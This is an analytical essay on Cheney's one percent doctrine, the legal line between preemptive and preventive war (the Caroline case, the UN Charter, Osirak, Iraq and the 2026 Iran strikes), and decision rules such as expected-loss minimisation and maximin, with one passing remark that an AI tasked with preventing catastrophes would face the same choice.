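# The One Percent Doctrine and Preventive War: Reasoning from Worst Cases, and How an AI Could Inherit It

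## What Cheney said in 2001 and how it became a doctrine

The one percent doctrine holds that a government should respond to a threat of mass killing as if the threat were certain, even when the chance that it is real is only one in a hundred. The American journalist Ron Suskind, who used the phrase as the title of a 2006 book, attributes the doctrine to Dick Cheney, US vice president from 2001 to 2009, and to US policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

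The doctrine is part of an older argument about striking first. A state starts a preemptive war because it believes the other side is about to attack. It starts a preventive war to stop a threat that may arise later, when no attack is under way or about to begin. As a government becomes willing to act on lower probabilities, it moves from preemption towards prevention. An AI system with orders to prevent catastrophes would face the same choice, often with equally weak evidence.

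### The campfire meeting

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Cheney and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice in the White House Situation Room. According to Suskind in *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an extract from his book in Time magazine, the briefing was about intelligence reports that Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met a radical Pakistani nuclear scientist around a campfire in Kandahar, Afghanistan.

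By then the US government had acted on its suspicions. At its request, Pakistan had detained Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, both retired from Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, on 23 October. They had set up a charity, Ummah Tameer-e-Nau, whose stated purpose was relief work and investment in Afghanistan. Albright and Higgins (2002) pieced together their careers in *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists*. Mahmood had worked on Pakistan's secret uranium enrichment programme and designed the Khushab reactor, which can make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year. He had called Pakistan's nuclear capability the property of the whole Muslim community. He also thought that djinn, beings made of fire, might help solve the energy crisis, and he wrote a book linking revolutions to sunspots. Majeed was an expert in nuclear fuels.

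Accounts differ on how much help they gave. The White House said in December 2001 that people from the charity had met bin Laden several times and discussed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that Mahmood had described the infrastructure a nuclear weapons programme needs. A senior member of the Pakistani commission put the chance that the two had given the Taliban nuclear arms at "zero-less than zero", because such work takes dozens of people and millions of dollars. Other Pakistani officials warned reporters not to take the denials at face value. Mahmood's son told the Associated Press that bin Laden had asked outright how to make a bomb and that his father had refused to help, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Bin Laden sought Pakistani’s help to make nuclear weapons*. Mahmood himself said in a later interview, reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that he had only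 wanted money for a technical college in Kabul.

None of these witnesses is disinterested, and they agree on little except that Mahmood met bin Laden. The probability also depends on what counts as "help." By the end of 2001, the chance that somebody from the charity had talked to al-Qaeda about nuclear weapons was surely far above one percent. The chance that al-Qaeda would end up with a working bomb was lower because, as Albright and Higgins point out, the group would also have needed separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

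In Suskind's telling, Cheney called the prospect a "low-probability, high-impact event" and said the country would have to deal with it in a way it had not yet defined. He defined the response by the end of the briefing. In the passage Suskind read aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda develop a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". He then added: "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

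### Two claims in one remark

Cheney was making two claims. The first was about how probable a threat must be before the government acts on it. American civil courts ordinarily require a preponderance of evidence, meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. For this class of threat, Cheney replaced that standard with one chance in a hundred. Under the one percent rule, a government should respond to any threat above some low threshold of probability as if the threat were certain.

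His other claim separates response from analysis. Foreign policy officials had mostly based their actions on what they judged was probably happening. Suskind told The American Prospect that the doctrine cut that link and made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power.

The two claims fit together less easily than the remark suggests. Analysts still have to judge whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. Once they put it at one percent or higher, though, refining the estimate serves no purpose, because the doctrine calls for the same response to a 2 percent chance as to a 90 percent chance.

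In the case that prompted it, the remark was less drastic than it sounds. Acting as if the suspicion were certain meant getting Pakistan to hold and question some retired scientists and their associates, and listing the two men and their charity as supporters of terrorism. Many people who reject the doctrine would have done the same in response to a one percent chance of a nuclear-armed al-Qaeda. The doctrine is harder to defend when the response is itself very destructive.

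Suppose a smoke alarm sounds in a block of flats where a fire would do $200,000 of damage, and one alarm in a hundred signals a real fire. The expected loss is the damage multiplied by its probability, or $2,000 per alarm. Sending the caretaker to check costs a few dollars, so he should always go. But suppose the only available response is a sprinkler system that puts out any fire and ruins $50,000 worth of property. The sprinklers would be worth using if the fire were certain, but at a one percent chance they cost twenty-five times the expected loss they prevent. Someone who treats the one percent chance as a certainty would overlook this.

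The building's owner can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm here means acting against a threat that was not real, such as running the sprinklers when someone has only burnt toast. A missed threat is failing to act against a real one, as when the caretaker assumes the smoke is from toast and the flat burns. Lowering the threshold for action reduces missed threats but increases false alarms. The size of that increase depends on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among all the cases that might arouse suspicion. If there are a thousand alarms a year and only ten are fires, an owner who runs the sprinklers every time will miss no fires but soak 990 flats for no reason.

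Cheney's remark addresses only the risk of missing a real threat, which is understandable two months after September 11, when the whole government expected a second wave of attacks. There was no base rate because no terrorist group had ever had a nuclear bomb. This suggests that "one percent" meant "even if it is very unlikely" and that nobody had calculated it.

### From the Situation Room to the speeches

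Cheney's sentence did not become public until 2006, but the president made a related argument in public much sooner. In *Graduation Speech at West Point*, Bush (2002) told cadets on 1 June that the two main strategies of the Cold War no longer covered every case. He said that deterrence, the promise of massive retaliation, meant nothing to terrorist networks with no country or citizens to defend, and that containment would fail against "unbalanced dictators" who could fire weapons of mass destruction on missiles or secretly give them to terrorists. "If we wait for threats to fully materialize," he said, "we will have waited too long."

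Bush meant the speech as a change of policy. The Washington Examiner's *Bush's Big Speech* quotes a senior White House aide who summed up the speech's importance in one word, "Preemption", and reports that Bush wanted to be more explicit than he had been in January's State of the Union address.

"Preemption" was a poor name for the idea. *Bush and Preventive War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that every president had reserved the right to preempt an urgent, imminent threat. Bush also claimed a right to disarm an enemy whose weapons might threaten America in the future, which is prevention. The military's own explanations blurred the distinction. An account carried by NORTHCOM, the US command responsible for defending North America, defined preemption as attacking a threat before it materializes, which describes prevention. But it illustrated the definition with a case of preemption,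 Israel's 1967 strike on the Egyptian air force when, by that account, Egypt was poised to attack.

In September the argument became official strategy. *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (White House, 2002) acknowledged that lawyers had often accepted a first strike only against an imminent threat, usually a visible mobilization of armies, navies and air forces. It proposed to "adapt" that condition to enemies whose weapons are easy to hide and can be used without warning. It argued that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of doing nothing and the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

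That sentence is more modest than the one percent doctrine, though it is often read as an official version of it. It allows for uncertainty about when and where an enemy will attack, whereas Cheney's remark was about uncertainty over whether there is an attack to stop. The White House also set limits, saying that the United States would not use force in every case, would proceed deliberately, "weighing the consequences of our actions", and would build better intelligence to support preemptive options. Someone who applied the one percent rule literally would have much less use for any of this. Still, the reasoning is similar, because a larger threat strengthens the case for acting and nothing in the sentence lets a low probability weaken it.

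Officials' arguments about Iraq that autumn come closer to Cheney's. On CNN's *Late Edition* (2002) on 8 September, Wolf Blitzer asked Rice how close Saddam Hussein was to a nuclear capability. Rice answered that there would always be some uncertainty, but that nobody wanted the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud. Nor did anyone want to wait for "100 percent surety", she said, because the only moment of complete certainty might be when something landed on American soil. She also shifted the burden of proof from the United States to Saddam Hussein, arguing that he had to show he had disarmed because Iraq had signed an obligation to do so after the Gulf War of 1991.

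A month later Bush (2002), in *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio*, used the same image when he warned against waiting for final proof, "the smoking gun, that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". He said of how close Iraq was to a bomb, "we don't know exactly, and that's the problem", and went on to say that Americans had "every reason to assume the worst".

Rice was right that nobody should demand certainty before acting against a nuclear threat. But there is a great deal of room between 100 percent and one percent, and an argument against the first does nothing to establish the second. In both appearances ignorance counts as a reason to act, where an analyst might have taken it as a reason to go and look. (Bush did also call for new inspections, on much tougher terms.)

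Neither of them, though, told the public that the danger was improbable. Bush stated as fact that Iraq "possesses and produces chemical and biological weapons". The small chance was that Iraq, which "could decide on any given day" to do so, would give such a weapon to terrorists. The case for the war that began the following March therefore combined a confident claim about Iraq's weapons with a worst case about their use.

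### A working rule or a name for a mood

The source for the quotation is Suskind's book. Suskind, who won a Pulitzer Prize at the Wall Street Journal, was not in the Situation Room, and he published the quotation more than four years after the meeting. Small details vary between tellings. The campfire scene has one scientist in Time and more than one on television, and the PBS NewsHour transcript names Zarqawi, a different militant, instead of Zawahiri. Suskind was also writing about a quarrel between the CIA and the vice president's circle. When The American Prospect asked whether his sympathies lay with Tenet, he denied any personal allegiance but said the White House had felt an "irresistible political urge" to blame the agency for its own failures.

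Several former officials disputed other parts of the book. John McLaughlin, once acting director of the CIA, rejected Suskind's view that Abu Zubaydah, a captured al-Qaeda figure, had been unimportant. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, doubted the account of a plot to release cyanide in the New York subway. Tenet's memoir later gave Suskind some support on the plot. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda’s primary threat is nuclear, book says*, Tenet confirmed that Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack on the subway, and that the CIA heard of a meeting between the Pakistani charity and bin Laden about building a nuclear device. But Tenet is an obvious candidate for one of Suskind's sources, which weakens this support, and the report doesn't mention Cheney's reply. Cheney probably said something close to the famous sentence, though the exact wording is less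 certain.

Suskind says that the doctrine guided US policy for years, but the government does not seem to have applied it as a rule. The 2002 strategy contains no numerical threshold, and a government that acted on every one percent chance would have acted far more often. The White House itself described North Korea as the world's principal seller of ballistic missiles and as a country developing its own weapons of mass destruction. That threat would easily have exceeded one percent, yet the United States did not invade. In Cincinnati, Bush explained the choice of Iraq by comparing it with other dangers and concluding that it "stands alone". The one percent rule would have made that comparison unnecessary. The record better fits a general attitude among officials who had been badly surprised once and, when intelligence was ambiguous, treated doubt as a reason to act.

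It is less clear what Cheney thought of the label. On Conversations with Bill Kristol in 2025, his biographer Steve Hayes called him "sort of the intellectual architect" of the response to September 11. Hayes was describing Cheney's influence, and his remark doesn't establish whether Cheney would have accepted Suskind's summary of his thinking. Cheney did use the term "Bush Doctrine" in public. In a June 2003 speech, he advised anyone who doubted its seriousness to consider what had happened to the Taliban and to Saddam Hussein's regime.

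## Preemptive and preventive war: where the line runs

The two regimes Cheney named fell in different kinds of war. The United States attacked the Taliban, who sheltered al-Qaeda's leaders, after al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people in America. It attacked Iraq because of what Saddam Hussein might do later. Cheney put both wars under the Bush Doctrine, but they have little in common legally. Most of the difference concerns imminence, the condition that an attack is so near that there is no other way left to avert it.

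Three things separate a preemptive war from a preventive one: evidence that the other side has decided to attack, how near the attack is, and whether anything short of war would still stop it.

Suppose a government intercepts an order for a neighbour's bombers to take off at dawn. The neighbour has decided to attack, and the few hours left are not enough for diplomacy. Bombing the runway that night would be preemptive. Now suppose the government learns instead that the neighbour is building an aircraft factory. The neighbour will be able to build bombers and may be hostile, but it may never attack, and there will be years to try diplomacy, sanctions, deterrence or better air defences. Bombing the factory would be preventive.

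Real cases are messier because some of the three conditions can hold without the others. A government might have excellent evidence of a plan to attack in two years. It might see an army on its border and not know whether the army has orders to cross. Or it might believe that its only chance to stop an attack will come long before the attack itself, and this last situation has caused most of the trouble since 2001.

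### Webster and the Caroline

The usual legal test for a preemptive strike comes from a dispute over an American steamer, the Caroline. In 1837 Britain was fighting a rebellion in Canada, and the Caroline was carrying men and munitions to rebels, most of them American, who held Navy Island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December a British-Canadian party crossed to the American shore, set the ship on fire and sent it down the river towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died.

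Britain pleaded self-defence. Green writes in *Docking the Caroline* that the argument dragged on partly because the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, took more than three years to answer an American letter. The dispute became dangerous when New York tried a British subject for murder over the raid, though he was acquitted. In April 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He repeated this standard the following year to Lord Ashburton, a British envoy.

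Webster wrote that to meet this rule, Britain would have to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that the attack could not have waited until daylight, that seizing the ship would not have been enough, and that the raiders did nothing excessive. Ashburton accepted the rule and, unlike Webster, thought the raid had met it.

Lawyers now call this the Caroline test and apply it to attacks that have not yet started, which is odd because the British raid was meant to weaken an attack that was already weeks old. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, reviews a history of the affair by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese. By the time of the raid, the rebels had occupied Canadian territory and had been shelling the mainland. Forcese calls the later use of the case "astonishing", and Waxman agrees, admitting that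 he has made the same mistake. Because the attack had already begun, Webster never had to say how sure a government must be that an attack is coming. The one percent doctrine requires very little such certainty.

Green also questions whether the test was ever law. He points out that Britain's bombardment of Copenhagen in 1807 and America's incursions into Spanish Florida in 1817 would probably have failed it, and that two governments cannot bind all the others by exchanging letters. He concludes that Webster's formula is a useful guide to the modern law but is not itself the law.

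Condoleezza Rice nonetheless cited Webster in the debate over Iraq, telling reporters in September 2002 that he had written "a very famous defense of anticipatory self-defense" (quoted in History News Network's *Would Daniel Webster Approve of an Attack on Iraq?*). Webster wrote it to reject Britain's plea of self-defence.

### The UN Charter

The UN Charter of 1945 is stricter than Webster's standard, at least on paper. Under Article 2(4), member states must refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force under Chapter VII. Under Article 51, states keep their "inherent right" to defend themselves and one another "if an armed attack occurs", provided they immediately report what they do to the Council.

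Read literally, the phrase "if an armed attack occurs" rules out preemption as well as prevention, and the government in the example would have to let the bombers take off. Some lawyers read it that way. Others emphasize the word "inherent" and argue that the Charter preserved whatever right states had before 1945, including a right to act against an attack that is about to begin. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, calls this right controversial and open to manipulation, but accepts it as part of customary law, which is formed by what states consistently do and regard as binding. On either reading, force must also be necessary, meaning that peaceful alternatives would not work, and proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than the threat requires.

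After the invasion of Iraq, Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a group of senior former officials, the United Nations High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, to re-examine these rules. In its 2004 report, the panel accepted preemption if the threatened attack was imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response was proportionate. It then considered the harder case of a threat that is real but distant, such as a hostile state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons.

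The panel presented the argument for acting alone fairly. Some harms, such as a terrorist group with a nuclear bomb, are so great that a state may feel it cannot risk waiting. Acting early may also do less damage, because it could avoid a nuclear exchange or the fallout from destroying a working reactor. But the panel answered that a state with good arguments and good evidence should take them to the Security Council. If the Council refuses, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and to consider force again later. To states that find this too slow, the panel replied, "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

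The panel still thought the Council could approve preventive force well before a threat became imminent, and might need to do so more readily. It objected to letting a state that felt threatened judge its own case. It also wanted credible evidence of both capability and specific intent, whereas Cheney had said that the response was not about analysis or evidence.

But this argument relies heavily on the words "by definition." A distant threat leaves time for other strategies only if the government can tell how distant it is, and with a hidden weapon it may not be able to. The Council is also a poor judge. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and the panel itself conceded that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive. The panel sensibly recommended reforming the Council, but that is little help to a government that thinks it may lose a city next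 year.

### Three hard cases: 1967, 1981 and 2003

Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is probably the best-known candidate for a justified preemptive strike. Arab armies had mobilized, and Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Many observers thought the attack justified for those reasons, according to The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005), but it meets the conditions only in part. An army on the border is good evidence that an attack could come soon but weaker evidence of a decision to attack, because governments also mobilize to threaten or deter. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, meant to attack.

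If he did not, Israel acted on a false alarm, though perhaps a reasonable one. The Stanley Center, an American policy foundation, addressed this possibility by putting the burden of proof on the state that strikes first. That state would have to show that the attack it faced was real and imminent, and if it turned out to be wrong, it might face a judgment, "if only political". Rice had put the burden on the other side in 2002, when she said Saddam Hussein had to prove that he had disarmed.

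In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. This time Israel could not cite a mobilization as justification. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The United States argued that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the mere ability to destroy another country did not justify using force against Iraq in self-defence. Brian Finucane, a lawyer who used to help draft US letters to the Council on the use of force, quotes this position in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. The raid was preventive, and in 1981 that was enough to make it illegal, whatever its effect on Iraq's nuclear programme.

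The 2003 invasion of Iraq is harder to classify because Washington made a preventive case to the public but relied on a different legal argument. As Finucane stresses, the formal legal ground was that Iraq had materially breached the Security Council resolution that set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire. On this view, the United States was enforcing the Council's demands and needed no new theory of self-defence. Many governments also rejected this argument, since the Council had not approved the invasion. But it had a clear advantage for Washington because few other countries were under a ceasefire resolution, whereas any country, including America's rivals, could have claimed a right of preventive self-defence.

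Finucane adds that the US government has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defence. That may be true of its formal legal claims, but it is harder to reconcile with the broader policy declared in the 2002 National Security Strategy, where the White House proposed to "adapt" imminence to threats of uncertain time and place.

### How far imminence can stretch

The case for loosening the test is serious. Webster's wording suits an enemy whose preparations are visible, but a terrorist cell has no army to mobilize, and a missile may arrive within minutes of its launch. A state that has to wait until an attack is hours away may no longer be able to stop it. Perhaps, then, the legal test should depend on how many chances the defender has left rather than how many hours. D'Alessandra calls the older standard temporal imminence, meaning the attack is already on its way, and the newer one contextual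 imminence, meaning the state has reached its "last window of opportunity" to stop it.

The best-known attempt to write this down is by Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office. Governments had been discussing the matter among themselves, largely out of public view, and Bethlehem (2012), in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State’s Right of Self-Defense*, tried to say where they should come out. He would judge imminence by all the circumstances, including:

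- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern
- the likely scale of the harm
- whether there will be later chances to act effectively with less collateral damage

A state does not need to know exactly where or how an attack will come, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. The Obama administration used the same list, almost word for word, in a 2016 report on its use of force.

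Bethlehem's principles include probability as a factor, so they differ from the one percent rule, but they don't specify how much each factor should count. An attack with a one percent chance of killing 500,000 people has the same expected death toll as one that would certainly kill 5,000. A lawyer who gave enough weight to the scale of the harm could therefore apply the principles and reach a position close to Cheney's.

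Critics reply that a test this loose excludes nothing. Any rival that is growing stronger is easier to hit now than later, so the window is always closing. Its hostile speeches can be cited as the motive, and its secrecy as the reason there is no evidence of a plan. Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor would pass easily, because Iraq was openly hostile to Israel and bombing the reactor after it had started running would have risked spreading fallout. Israel's enemies could use the test as well. By early 2026 the United States and Israel had already bombed Iran once, and President Donald Trump was threatening to bomb it again. Iran could have argued that its last good chance to hit American bases was before the bombers took off. Few people who defend the "last window" test would accept that argument from Iran.

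I think the critics are right about how governments are likely to use the test, though not about every version of it.

The Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law on cyber operations written by an international group of experts, has a tighter test. As quoted in Charles Dunlap's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), the test is whether a failure to act now would leave the state unable to defend itself "when that attack actually starts". This wording assumes that an attack is coming. It relaxes the rule about when a state may respond but doesn't change how sure the state must be. The Osirak strike would fail this test, because the United States saw no evidence in 1981 that Iraq was planning to attack anyone.

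The trouble starts when a government relaxes both requirements at once, treating capability and hostility as proof that an adversary has decided to attack, and a closing window to act as proof that the attack is near. Bethlehem himself wrote that a legal principle must be capable of objective application and must not look self-serving. The five factors do not obviously meet that standard, because they are unweighted and the state that wants to strike assesses them using its own secret intelligence.

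### The attack on Iran in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Eight months earlier they had bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war that ended in a ceasefire.

Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, gave the official legal justification in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He invoked America's right of self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel, and said that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures. He wrote that any analysis of imminence must account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". His examples began with the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979.

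A record like that is evidence, since a government that has often attacked is more likely to attack again. But most of that 47-year history would have supported a strike in 2006 or 2016 just as well, so it cannot show that an attack is imminent at a particular moment.

On 2 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a more specific justification. He said the United States struck first because Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. Rubio later took the claim back, but it at least has the form of a preemptive argument. D'Alessandra answers it by citing the legal scholar Eliav Lieblich, who argues that a state cannot preempt the response to an attack in which it is involved, and that if it has influence over the country planning to strike first, it must use that influence to stop the strike.

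He also said that in a year or eighteen months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could do anything about it. That argument is clearly preventive, as is the aim the White House (2026) reported to Congress, to ensure that Iran's government "ceases being a threat".

In April the State Department changed its approach. Its legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published an opinion on the department's website, but the department did not send it to the press, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026). In the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), Rubinstein argued that the war was already under way before February. Iran and the militias it supports had carried out well over 100 attacks on Americans in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, and Iran had fired missiles at Israel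 twice in 2024. He argued that these attacks had created an armed conflict, and that the ceasefire of June 2025 paused it for negotiations, which failed, but lacked the stability and permanence that mark the end of a conflict. In his view, a state does not have to show again during an ongoing conflict that an attack is imminent or that force is necessary. Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

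If he is right, the distinction between preemption and prevention does not matter here, because the United States was responding to attacks that had already happened. Several experts on military law take this view. The law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, whom Dunlap quotes, say that the right of self-defence continues until Iran loses either the will or the capacity to attack. In Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior lawyer, treats the operation as part of an existing conflict. Dunlap adds that a series of small attacks can amount to one armed attack, a doctrine that several states have relied on.

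Dunlap also defends the war on the ground that Rubinstein gave up. Iran had amassed about 970 pounds of highly enriched uranium by June 2025, its air defences were weak and it was trying to buy new ones, so the opportunity might not have come again. *Legal Position* (2026), from the Israeli advocacy group the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, goes further and argues that the attack met even the Caroline test, because Iran's "breakout capacity" had fallen to zero, leaving no time to stop it from getting a bomb. That is hard to reconcile with Rubio's remark shortly before the war that Iran was "not enriching right now".

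Finucane criticizes the State Department's theory in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*. He argues that the existence of an armed conflict determines which rules soldiers must follow when they fight, not whether a state may resort to force. Capturing a single soldier can be enough to create an armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine had been in one since 2014, but that did not make Russia's February 2022 invasion lawful. Rubinstein's main authority, a 2016 speech by an earlier legal adviser, was about armed groups and applied only where the state's initial resort to force was lawful.

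The administration's own statements also count against the claim that the conflict had continued. In June 2025 Trump declared the "Official END" of the war, and that October the State Department listed Israel and Iran among eight wars he had ended. Finucane notes that if the conflict had continued, the president had long since passed the 60-day limit that US law sets on hostilities without approval from Congress.

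Two Israeli scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, are also doubtful, though they gave weight to the imminence of the nuclear threat when they assessed the strikes of June 2025. D'Alessandra quotes them as saying that the ceasefires made it harder to describe Iran as still engaged in an armed attack, and that the June bombing made the threat less imminent by setting back Iran's nuclear programme. Omani mediators expected technical talks to continue the week after the attack. D'Alessandra concludes that the war was unlawful unless evidence of an imminent Iranian attack emerges. Some scholars suspect that other governments regard the war as illegal but legitimate, which raises the separate question of whether a preventive war can be just.

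The critics have the stronger legal argument. The theory of a continuing conflict has some merit, because the militia attacks were real and ceasefires do break down. But Rubinstein cites no Iranian attack on either country between the June ceasefire and the following February. If eight months with no cited attack and a presidential announcement that the war is over are not enough to end a conflict, a government could treat one as legally ongoing until it next wanted to strike.

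Rubinstein's footnotes suggest that he thought the older question still mattered. In one, he cites Bethlehem, whose principles were written for attacks by armed groups, to support a broad approach to imminence against a state. In another, he argues that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack by Iran would come before Iran had a nuclear weapon. In 1981 the United States had held that even possessing the means to destroy another country was not enough to justify an attack.

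## Treating one percent as certain: the rule as a way of deciding

Bethlehem's principles leave open how probable an attack must be before a state may use force to stop it. Cheney gave a number, so the one percent rule can be checked with arithmetic.

A government that follows the rule first asks whether the chance of a catastrophe is at least one percent. If it is, the government treats the chance as 100 percent and picks whatever response would be best in that case. That doesn't justify every response. Even a government that was certain to lose a million people should refuse to kill two million to save them. The rule doesn't cover chances below one percent.

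### A threat to a million people

Suppose a threat would kill 1,000,000 people and has a 1 percent chance of being real. The government can remove 80 percent of the danger by acting. The expected loss from doing nothing is 10,000 lives, and acting would save an expected 8,000 of them.

Whether acting is worthwhile depends on how much harm it would do. Suppose the action is a war that would kill 200,000 people, and would save 800,000 if the threat were real. At a one percent probability, the war would save an expected 8,000 lives, so a government that wanted to minimise expected loss would stay out. The break-even probability, at which acting and not acting have equal expected loss, is the number of deaths the war would cause divided by the number of lives it would save if the threat were certain, which is 200,000 divided by 800,000, or 25 percent. A government following the one percent rule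 would go to war anyway, because it treats the threat as certain and so compares 200,000 deaths with 800,000 lives saved.

Now suppose the action is a police operation whose expense and disruption are together as bad as losing 100 lives. The break-even probability falls to 0.0125 percent, or one chance in 8,000. At one percent, the threat is eighty times as likely as that, so both methods lead to action.

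For a threat at exactly one percent, the two methods agree on every response that costs fewer than 8,000 lives. They also agree in rejecting any response that costs more than 800,000, since that would be too much even if the threat were certain. Between those figures, a government that follows the rule acts when it should not, and at the top of the range it pays a hundred times what the protection is worth. For threats above the threshold, then, the rule misleads only where the response is costly. (It has a smaller flaw below the threshold. At a 0.5 percent chance the police operation would still save 4,000 lives for the price of 100, and the rule gives no reason to bother.)

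The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives an example of a harmful response in the London Review of Books. Many opponents of torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is about to go off. In practice, an interrogator would have to know that there was a bomb, that this prisoner knew where it was, and that the police could reach it in time. Under the one percent rule, a one percent chance that all three were true would be enough. If each condition independently had a one in four chance of being true, the chance of all three would be about 1.6 percent. An interrogator following the rule could therefore torture more than sixty prisoners for every one whose information could save the city.

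### Maximin and Sunstein's principle

The one percent rule, which people often call worst-case thinking, differs from maximin, the best-known rule for worst cases. Maximin means choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities.

Whether maximin favours war depends on how the war would remove 80 percent of the danger, even though this makes no difference to the expected loss. Suppose the war would limit the damage, so that a real threat would kill 200,000 people instead of a million. The worst outcome of fighting would then be 400,000 deaths, including those in the war, and maximin would favour fighting. If the war instead had an 80 percent chance of stopping the attack and a 20 percent chance of achieving nothing, the worst outcome of fighting would be 1,200,000 deaths, against 1,000,000 for staying out, so maximin would favour peace. If the police operation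 could fail in the same way, maximin would rule it out too, because the worst case would be a million deaths plus the cost of the operation.

This strange result comes from ignoring probabilities completely. Maximin is more attractive when nobody has any idea what the probabilities are, because to use it an official needs to know only the possible outcomes and how bad each would be.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has tried to find a position between maximin and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. His position is a precautionary principle, which calls for protective action before a harm is proved likely. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians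 put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and people sometimes face uncertainty, where they can't estimate probabilities, rather than risk, where they can.

The points about human error and political delay are reasons to calculate the expected loss properly and then act on it. They don't justify a war whose losses are twenty-five times those it is expected to prevent. Uncertainty could justify going further when there is no probability from which to calculate an expected loss, but Cheney specified a one percent chance.

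According to City Journal, Sunstein rejects the one percent doctrine partly because preventing one catastrophe can cause another, as when a long war creates more terrorists. Waldron reports that Sunstein's 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios* makes a closely related objection, that the doctrine takes too little account of the downsides of the response.

| Way of deciding | What an official needs to know | War costing 200,000 lives | Police operation costing 100 |
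|---|---|---|---|
| One percent rule | Whether the chance is at least 1 percent, the size of the harm, how well the response works and what it costs | Act | Act |
| Minimising expected loss | The same, but with an actual estimate of the probability | Don't act | Act |
| Maximin | The possible outcomes and how bad each is | Act only if the war would limit the damage for certain | Act only if the operation would limit the damage for certain |
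| Sunstein's principle | Whether a catastrophe is possible, whether anyone can estimate its probability, and the costs of precaution | Probably don't act | Act |

Minimising expected loss gives the most sensible answers here, but it requires the most information. Regulation's *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008), an article on American defence policy, recommends cost-benefit analysis but admits that it relies on figures nobody has for the size and likelihood of the harm. This is a serious problem, though less serious than it looks when the break-even probability is 25 percent or 0.0125 percent, because an official can often tell whether a threat's probability is above or below such a threshold without knowing it exactly.

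### Where the rule breaks down

Even if one percent were the right threshold, the rule's result would depend on how analysts divide up a threat. Suppose they think there is a 2 percent chance that a hostile state will give a nuclear weapon to one of four terrorist groups, with each group equally likely to get it. If they write one report about the state, the threat is above the threshold and the government must treat it as certain. If they write four reports, one on each group, each threat has a probability of 0.5 percent and the rule requires nothing. Yet the expected loss is the same in both cases, at 20,000 lives for a bomb that would kill a million people.

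This leaves officials free to combine threats until they pass one percent if they want to act, or to divide them if they don't. In *Summer Reading*, the programmer and author Charles Petzold (2006) points out that the threshold is very easy to meet in any case, because even a hunch has some chance of being right.

The rule also applies to catastrophes that the response might cause. Suppose the United States had answered the campfire meeting by bombing Pakistan's nuclear laboratories. There would surely have been at least a one percent chance that this would lead to a nuclear war, or that the Pakistani army would lose control of some of its weapons. The government would then have to treat both the al-Qaeda bomb and the nuclear war as certain, so the rule would require it both to attack and not to attack.

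A defender of the rule could reply that the government should treat both dangers as certain and avoid the larger one. That produces an answer, but it can be a terrible one. If waiting carried a 1 percent chance of losing two cities and attacking carried a 60 percent chance of losing one, the government would attack.

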